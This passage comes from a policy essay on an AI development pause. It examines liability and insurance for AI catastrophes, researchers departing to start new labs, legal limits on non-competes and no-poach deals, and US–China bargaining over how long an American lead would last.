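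Executives could be held personally liable, but their wealth would cover little of the harm. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of the Fukushima nuclear plant's owner to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, about $95 billion. None of them could have paid, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Prison can punish even people who cannot pay. In 2015 an American judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, who had run a peanut company, to 28 years for knowingly shipping contaminated food linked to nine deaths. Prosecutors had emails showing what he knew, so executives might respond to such a law by avoiding learning about dangers. Criminal penalties would still affect the person who decides to cheat more than larger fines would.

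### The nuclear insurance pool

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

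The system has worked for the accidents so far. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has reached the second layer. Fukushima's damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, while liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

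The shared layer would give each AI developer a reason to find out how carefully its rivals worked, because it would have to pay for their disasters. But to cover $2 trillion, half a dozen developers would each owe about $333 billion, and some could not pay. Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Act to get reactors built, whereas a pause is meant to slow AI development. Critics call the cap a subsidy, and a similar cap for AI could speed up the race.

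### AI liability and insurance in 2026

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI disasters, so victims mostly rely on ordinary state law, including negligence. The first large group of lawsuits concerns harm from chatbots, including suicides. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and victims do not have to prove negligence.

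American lawmakers have several proposals:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.
- Senators have debated a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws.
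- A group of senators from both parties wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would impose strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

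None of these appears to have become law by early December. The model bill would help victims win lawsuits and stop developers from passing the cost to their customers by contract, but it could not ensure that a developer had enough money to pay. The Senate draft is more promising on that point because it would let officials act before any harm occurred.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson pool covers those, and AI has no such pool. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation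 and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an insurance market that would speed up AI adoption. The exclusions probably deter businesses from using AI more than they slow developers' research.

Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a thousandth of the harm in the example.

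### When a state causes the harm

The United States or China could raise $2 trillion through taxes and borrowing, so neither is judgment-proof in the way a company is, but making them pay is difficult. Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a state without its consent, with some exceptions. In 1947 fertiliser from a US government programme exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims in 1953 because the law did not allow lawsuits over officials' policy decisions. Congress chose to pay some compensation two years later.

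Foreign governments are even harder to hold liable. Missouri sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic, and American courts threw out most of the case on grounds of immunity. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on the one remaining claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment. China did not take part in the case and rejected the judgment.

Governments can bring claims against one another under state responsibility, the rule that a state must make good the damage caused by its breaches of international law. A state can also be responsible for damage caused by private companies. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal held Canada liable for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged crops in Washington State. By analogy, the United States might owe compensation for harm that an American developer's AI agents did abroad, although in Trail Smelter Canada had agreed to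 let the tribunal decide.

The clearest example of one state paying another for an accident with a dangerous technology is the Soviet Union's payment to Canada over the satellite Cosmos 954. The satellite, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978, and some of the fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canada based its claim mainly on a 1972 convention that makes a state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the ground. It claimed C$6.04 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million (Government of Canada, *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981).

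*After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) reports that Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the clean-up but claimed only its extra costs. The Soviet Union so paid about a fifth of the total, three years later and without expressly admitting liability. Canada had unusually strong evidence, including a fragment with Cyrillic lettering and Soviet admissions that the satellite was theirs. A government whose AI agents damaged another country's computers might deny it, and no comparable treaty makes states absolutely liable for damage done by AI.

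### What leaders stand to lose

Political leaders are better protected from financial loss than shareholders. Taxpayers would pay any compensation the government owed, possibly after the leader had left office, whereas shareholders could lose their whole investment. An American president cannot be sued for damages over official acts, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents also have broad immunity from prosecution for those acts.

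Leaders can still lose office over an accident, depending on the political system. Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, resigned within six months of the Fukushima accident, after heavy criticism of his response. After Chernobyl, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director to ten years in a labour camp, while Mikhail Gorbachev led the country for another five years. A leader who loses a war or is overthrown may face prison or death, which no shareholder risks by owning shares. Leaders may therefore fear a rival's victory more than an accident in their own programme, which would give them a reason to keep racing.

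## Researchers who leave and start new labs

An agreement to pause binds the companies that sign it, but researchers who disagree with the pause can leave to join a company that didn't sign or start a new one. The people least worried about the dangers of AI would probably leave first, so companies outside the agreement would gain skilled staff and perhaps become less cautious. Even if contracts bar departing researchers from taking documents, they will still remember which experiments worked and which wasted months.

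Companies struggle to keep researchers even at enormous expense. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start his own company. He co-led work on Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's work on protein structure, left for Anthropic the same week.

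### From resignation to a competitive model

A researcher who wants to build a competing model needs colleagues, money, computing power and time. Colleagues and money have become fairly easy to find. *The rise of the NeoLab*, published by radical.vc, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in several new labs, counts more than 40 founders who came from Google DeepMind alone. It estimates that over 40 new labs have raised $40 billion in about three years. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

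It is hard for a new lab to keep its researchers. Low (2026) describes pay offers of more than $300 million from the largest technology companies. Thinking Machines, a lab founded in 2025, lost one founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI the following January.

Computing power is the hardest resource for a new lab to get. Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a new lab with $1 billion would run out in less than three weeks, and the whole $40 billion would last about two years. Money alone may not be enough, because suppliers have already promised much of their capacity to others. radical.vc considers guaranteed access to chips over several years a tighter constraint than capital. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) adds that established companies have more data and can tolerate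 losses for longer.

A long pause would lower this barrier, because the models that new labs had to match would stop improving. Suppose a frontier training run costs $3 billion when the pause begins, and each year better algorithms triple what the same computing power can achieve, roughly the rate RAND researchers have estimated. A new lab could match the paused companies for $1 billion after one year and about $330 million after two. The cost would fall more slowly if the pause also slowed work on algorithms, since much of that work happens inside the leading companies.

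### How near the frontier new labs have come

Anthropic is the clearest success. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, and it raised about $700 million by the spring of 2022. It released its first model in March 2023. In March 2024, about three years after its founding, its Claude 3 Opus beat OpenAI's best model on many standard tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* now ranks an Anthropic model first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65.

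Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that year. The lab released its first model, Inkling, 17 months after its founding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) described the model as "not the strongest overall model available today". The lab's next model, released in November, scored 31 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That is less than half of Anthropic's score, but a small model is not a fair test of the lab, and this one matched Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller Google model. Thinking Machines also planned to publish the model's weights, which would let any other non-member build on its work.

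Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026 without releasing anything, though it might soon unveil its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Because it has released nothing, its distance from the frontier is unknown. An investment from the chipmaker Nvidia should increase the lab's computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Press reports put the investment at $5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), which found only 33 people on LinkedIn who listed the lab as their employer.

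Meta already had the money and data centres that new labs lack, and in the summer of 2025 it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with pay packages that reportedly exceeded $100 million for some. Even with these advantages, more than a year later it had not reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held the first five places and Google the sixth (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

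Several more labs raised money in 2026, too recently to judge them by their models:

- Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Four of the six "cofounders" it later hired also came from DeepMind.
- Emulate, another lab started by former DeepMind researchers, was seeking up to $700 million in September (Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).
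- Mirendil was founded by two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year. It raised $200 million in June to sell self-improving AI research to other organisations (Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*), and a further $1 billion in November (Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*).

Mirendil is the most worrying of these labs for a pause meant to halt AI development before recursive self-improvement, because it intends to sell the work that the pause would restrict.

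On this record, companies founded after a pause began would be unlikely to catch up within six months, but they could undermine a pause of two or three years. An established non-member with plenty of chips is a more immediate threat, because a researcher who leaves a paused company could be working there within weeks.

### Why California employers can't stop them

In a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both based, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. Since 2024, its law has expressly covered clauses signed in other states.

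Employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and Uber later bought his new company. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Trump pardoned him before he served it. A researcher who takes no files leaves much less evidence. Courts in some states can stop an employee from taking a new job if they find that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected that approach.

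The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Each company would have preferred to keep its staff, but the region gained as people carried know-how from one employer to another. During a pause, departing researchers would likewise carry know-how from companies in the agreement to companies still racing.

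Later studies mostly support Gilson, though the measured effects are modest. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed jobs more often in California than elsewhere, but workers in other industries did not, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Michigan provided a better test when it began allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) estimated that inventors there then became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in comparable states. Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that job changes rose by 11%.

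Non-competes would slow departures to new labs but not stop them. British courts can enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had paid some staff not to work for up to a year. Yet DeepMind has produced more founders of new labs than the other three frontier developers in radical.vc's count combined, though some of those founders may have worked in its California offices. If a pause in AI development were short, a year-long non-compete could still keep researchers from joining or starting a new lab until it ended.

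### Promises not to hire one another's staff

The paused companies might be tempted to agree not to recruit one another's researchers. Antitrust law treats employers as competing buyers of labour, so a bare no-poach agreement is ordinarily illegal per se, just as an agreement between sellers to divide up customers is.

The best-known case began in 2010, when the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled without paying fines, but about 64,000 employees brought their own case. Their lawyers obtained emails in which Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about a Google recruiter. In another email, Schmidt said he preferred to share the no-call rules verbally because he didn't want a "paper trail over which we can be sued later". The companies, along with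 Lucasfilm, paid the employees $435 million.

A court might judge a no-hire clause more leniently if it were reasonably necessary to a lawful collaboration, but that would not help companies whose pause was itself illegal. The clause would also work badly, because it would block moves between members, which do little harm to a pause, and leave non-members as the only option for researchers who wanted to move.

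### How departures can help a pause

People who leave also take their concerns about safety with them. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more focus on safety. 刘 (2026) reports in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for the evaluator METR in September 2026, turning down OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR at about the same time. Evaluators who have worked inside frontier developers should have a better idea of where to look for a breach.

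Companies also learn about their rivals from the people they hire. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a secret training run and 12% leave each year. About 30 will have left within three months, some to competitors. They still owe their old employer confidentiality, but a company planning to cheat would have to worry that any of them might reveal the run. A ban on employees moving between member companies would remove this source of information.

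Researchers can also push a company towards restraint by threatening to leave. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used this threat to bring back a dismissed chief executive. But by October 2026, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, elite researchers were leading a "rebellion" inside frontier companies. If those researchers want slower development, a company that broke a pause might lose some of the people it needed to gain a lead.

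### Limits that also cover newcomers

A pause agreed among named companies would have to sign up each new lab that somebody starts. Limiting the supply of computing power would avoid this problem, because every new lab needs chips and few companies can provide them.

Companies that supply new labs have reasons to resist limits on them. Nvidia invests in new labs more often than any venture capital firm, according to radical.vc. Google has invested in Mirendil and supplies computing power to Ineffable, so it could stop its own training and still profit from labs that carried on. An agreement to pause should therefore cover its members' sales to and investments in other labs, as well as what they build themselves.

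Competitors could not safely agree among themselves to keep chips from new AI labs. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a department store and several appliance makers could not lawfully agree to deny goods to a small shop next door. A joint refusal to sell chips would look similar, so the government would have to impose the limit.

A law could instead limit everyone in a country who trains a model above a certain size. California's SB 53 already defines frontier developers partly by whether they have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, so it can cover new labs. But if better algorithms keep tripling what the same computing power can do each year, in two years a training run just below the threshold would achieve what takes nine times as much computing power today. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold. A lab could also move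 abroad, and Safe Superintelligence already has an office in Tel Aviv.

Combining a domestic law with conditions on chip exports would work better than either alone. The law would cover labs at home, and the export conditions could reach labs that moved abroad. Neither would do much about researchers who improve algorithms with only a few chips.

### Scientists whom a state won't let leave

A government can restrict its scientists far more tightly than a company can. Americans with security clearances must report private trips abroad in advance, and revealing classified work at a new job is a crime. But most researchers at frontier companies have no clearance and can work for whomever they like.

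China goes further by restricting travel. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow officials to stop people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security", according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Officials had reportedly already stopped senior AI engineers from travelling, for fear that Western companies would recruit them. At the end of September, Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* reported that leading AI researchers, founders and managers, along with their spouses and children, now need Beijing's approval even for short private trips.

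Such limits would help China keep a pause at home, because researchers could not easily continue the work abroad. They would also make it harder for other countries to trust that pause. Vladimir Pasechnik could tell Britain about the Soviet biological weapons programme because his government had let him travel to Paris. A Chinese engineer whose whole family needs permission to leave has much less chance of doing the same.

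Restrictions can also backfire. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of being a communist. It kept him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led missile development.

### A. Q. Khan and the spread of centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case shows how much knowledge one departing specialist can take with him. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He copied designs and learned which companies supplied the parts. His employer became suspicious and moved him to other work, but he left for Pakistan in December 1975 and soon took charge of its enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because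 he had not properly received the summons.

Pakistan took roughly a decade to become able to build a bomb, even with Khan's designs and a government's money. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya spent years buying parts and also bought a bomb design, but it had enriched no uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003. It lacked the engineers and industry to use what it had bought, much as a new AI lab may lack chips. AI know-how may spread faster, though, because a lab that can rent a data centre doesn't have to build a factory first.

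After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to do civilian research. Paused AI companies could similarly keep their staff on full pay and move them to safety work. That might retain people who fear for their jobs, but probably not those who think the pause is a mistake.

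## How rivalry between states limits restraint by companies

Even if companies kept all their researchers through a pause, the pause could still fail if their government feared falling behind a rival state. The government might press companies to speed up, or refuse to pass the law that would make a joint slowdown legal. It might also want a deal with the rival but fail to get its legislature, army or industry to accept one.

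### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this double problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In a two-level game, each government bargains with the other and, at the same time, with the groups at home that have to accept the result. Putnam calls their acceptance ratification, which can be a formal vote or just the cooperation of generals, ministries and companies. A government's win-set is the set of deals its own side would ratify. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

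Suppose the United States and China negotiate equal caps on AI training, and China wants to buy American chips in return. Beijing would accept any quota of at least 300,000 chips a year, and Congress would allow up to 500,000. Any quota in that range is in both countries' win-sets, the sets of deals each could get approved at home. If opponents of chip sales cut Congress's limit to 200,000, no deal is possible, even if both presidents want one. A limit of 350,000 would help the American negotiators, who could truthfully say that Congress would reject anything higher. A small win-set can therefore get a government better terms, but it raises the risk of no deal.

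Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from what he calls involuntary defection, in which a leader makes an honest promise and then cannot get it ratified. The nuclear test ban treaty that the US Senate rejected in 1999 is an example. A rival that had already slowed its AI development would lose just as much from either kind of defection.

Talks can also enlarge a win-set. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam argued that none of them would have acted without the others, but also that each promise already had influential supporters in its own government. By that reasoning, an AI deal could give officials who already favour restraint a better argument at home, without having to convert either leadership. The theory explains past deals more easily than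 it predicts new ones, though, because nobody can see a win-set in advance.

### Who could block or demand a deal in Washington

The president decides whether talks begin, and Trump does not want a slowdown. The day after Amodei's first essay came out, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. That may not much widen the range of agreements the United States could ratify, since 34 senators can block a treaty and both parties want to be tough on China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, mentions that a House committee voted unanimously for a bill against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. American companies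 accuse Chinese ones of doing this with fake accounts.

American companies want different deals. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it would gain from an agreement that relaxed export controls. Amodei wrote in November that he wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That would rule out the concession China probably wants most and so shrink the American win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home.

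The armed forces could also object to foreign inspectors. In May the Pentagon arranged for eight technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Inspectors checking those companies would be working close to military secrets.

The employees who asked in July for an international effort are on the other side, as are voters who dislike data centres. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to discuss losing control of models and how to moderate the speed of development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. In November he described an understanding on military AI, which sets no limit on the speed of development. It is unclear what the dialogue itself has covered.

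### Who decides in Beijing

In China, Xi and the few other members of the Politburo Standing Committee would decide whether to accept a treaty, and no opposition party could vote it down. But generals, security officials, economic planners and provinces that have invested in AI could argue against a deal or carry it out half-heartedly. Because outsiders cannot see those arguments, Chinese negotiators have no easy way to prove that opposition at home limits what they can concede. American negotiators can point to how many senators would vote against a treaty.

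Chinese leaders have called AI dangerous, but they also object to other countries using the danger to hold China back. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

Amodei's September essay provoked the second response, because it also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but was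 openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The newspaper probably chose people who agreed with the ministry, so the interviews are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think in general. But Xiang's point is good, and few American supporters of the plan have answered it.

In June, after Anthropic first called for a pause mechanism, the Fudan researchers argued that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities, and that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. They also doubted Anthropic's motives. The company had filed for its stock listing three days before the call, and the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the NSA use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. The researchers added that the company's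 two limits on military use mainly protect Americans. This explains why a Chinese official might doubt an American company's warning, though it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

Some Chinese scientists favour limits close to those American companies now discuss. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024 in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. These Chinese scientists could be an influential minority like the one that mattered in Bonn, though outsiders can't tell how much influence they have.

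### Chinese companies and their state

Anthropic describes Chinese AI developers as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control", and several laws and events support that. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have had to register most public chatbots with the internet regulator. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, officials stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the world's largest.

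But Chinese AI companies also compete with one another and sometimes want things that the government does not. In 2025 regulators discouraged them from buying some Nvidia chips they wanted. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese developers complain about the shortage of American chips, while it is mainly officials and state media who call the export controls futile. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no concerted move by Beijing to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need.

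Beijing could probably make its companies slow down sooner than Washington could. The same power makes a Chinese company's own promise to slow down less convincing, because officials could order it to continue development in secret. Chinese observers have a similar worry about American companies. Liu Shaoshan, the third researcher in the Global Times, said that a company whose technology determines national security stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". A pact between American and Chinese developers would therefore need the support of both governments.

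### How companies promoted the race

American companies have used the rivalry to ask for money and to resist regulation. Transformer collects several examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
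- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI plan, and tied it to every proposal.

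Transformer's main funder also backed organisations that promoted chip controls, which the article discloses and criticises. Companies have used the same rivalry to support opposite policies. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

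The argument against regulation depends on how much the regulation would hold developers back. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules campaigners have actually proposed would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject testing, but a better reason to worry about halving the speed of development, which is a much larger sacrifice.

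Companies also ask governments to negotiate, as in the July statement and the third step of Amodei's plan. Altman was reportedly invited to the state dinner for Xi in September, while Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. What companies say to win an argument at home can make negotiation harder. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

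### How real the rivalry is

The rivalry between states is real, though companies can exaggerate it. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has since spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army uses models from the developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of drones. It also argues that if a Chinese company had developed a model like Mythos, Beijing would have had first use of a tool for finding software weaknesses. Anthropic benefits commercially from limits on Chinese competitors, but the army's purchases are independent evidence.

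Transformer makes a narrower objection, that China is not racing to build AGI. The main plan for China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If this is right, a slowdown by American companies might not lead China to rush ahead. But plans can change, and executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. Ordinary military rivalry would also be enough to make each government fear the other's lead.

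### How long a lead lasts

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could use AI-driven weapons to dominate them. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

The limit is easy to calculate. Let L be the American lead in months of progress, and let u and c be the speeds of the United States and China as fractions of full speed. The lead shrinks by c − u each month, so it lasts

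L / (c − u) months.

If the United States leads by nine months and slows to half speed, its lead lasts 9/0.5 = 18 months with China at full speed and 9/0.3 = 30 months with China at 80%. If China responds by speeding up to 120%, the lead lasts only about 13 months. The table applies the first two cases to other leads.

| American lead | China at full speed | China at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
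| 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 80 months |

These figures assume that a government uses up its whole lead, which none would plan to do. Keeping three months of a nine-month lead in reserve would cut the 18 months to 12. Officials could also overestimate the lead. If they believed it was eight months when it was really four, they might plan 16 months at half speed and end up four months behind.

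In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that a single number leaves out too much. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, which a better model does not supply by itself. He also cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large lead gives the United States time to slow down, but China may see it as a last chance to act.

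### Estimates of the lead

One of Reuters' sources put the gap between American and Chinese models at 90 days. Anthropic wrote in May that American models were at least several months ahead, and that tighter controls on chips and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The AI Futures Project estimates the gap at four to eight months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

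Most of these estimates rely on released models. The leading American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real lead may be longer. The lead could also vanish quickly if China stole one of those unreleased models.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so the lead shouldn't be measured in months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could make up lost time. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

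### How far Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, and they also use American discoveries about algorithms. If a share d of China's progress comes from the United States, then China's speed is

c = (1 − d) + d × u.

If d is 40% and the United States moves at half speed, China's speed falls to 60% + 20% = 80%. China would then slow as much as in the 30-month example, without agreeing to anything.

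The AI Futures Project thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the American lead is six months, the middle of the project's range, China would average half its present speed during that year, so d is about 50%. If the United States instead slowed to half speed, its lead would last 24 months, twice as long as if China's progress were independent of American progress.

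Nobody has measured d well. mtslive's *America First*, which argues that slowing American models might slow AI development worldwide, calls its own argument speculation and suggests that somebody should start measuring. It also notes that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American companies now use. The formula assumes that d stays constant, but Chinese developers would have less to copy as they got closer to American companies, and they could not overtake them by copying alone.

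The effect of an American slowdown also depends on which work slows. Anthropic's halt to general releases in November gives Chinese companies less to distil, while its own research continues. This protects the American lead but does much less to slow frontier development.

### Which step should come first

The AI Futures Project proposed in August that the United States should start with rules for its own companies and then try to extend them abroad. It could do this without any other country's consent. Auditors would gain experience that a later treaty could use, and China might copy the rules because it wants safe AI too. If China raced ahead instead, the United States could speed up again. In Putnam's terms, a domestic law would also settle part of the ratification in advance, since Congress would already have accepted limits on American companies. The drawback is that the United States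 would be making a concession without getting one in return, which would leave it less to offer in a negotiation unless it made clear that it would stop slowing down if China did not follow.

Trump opposes slowing AI development at all while China is competing, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him. Yet if the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States has more room to slow down. Sacks objects to government approval of models, not to slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he thinks companies worried about their models can slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and liability cannot make a company pay more than it has.

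Reaching an international deal first would address Trump's worry, because neither country would give up its position. It could also allow a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for this. But negotiations can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union needed about six to agree on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A six-month lead would last that long only if the United States slowed very little, to about 8 percentage points below China's pace.

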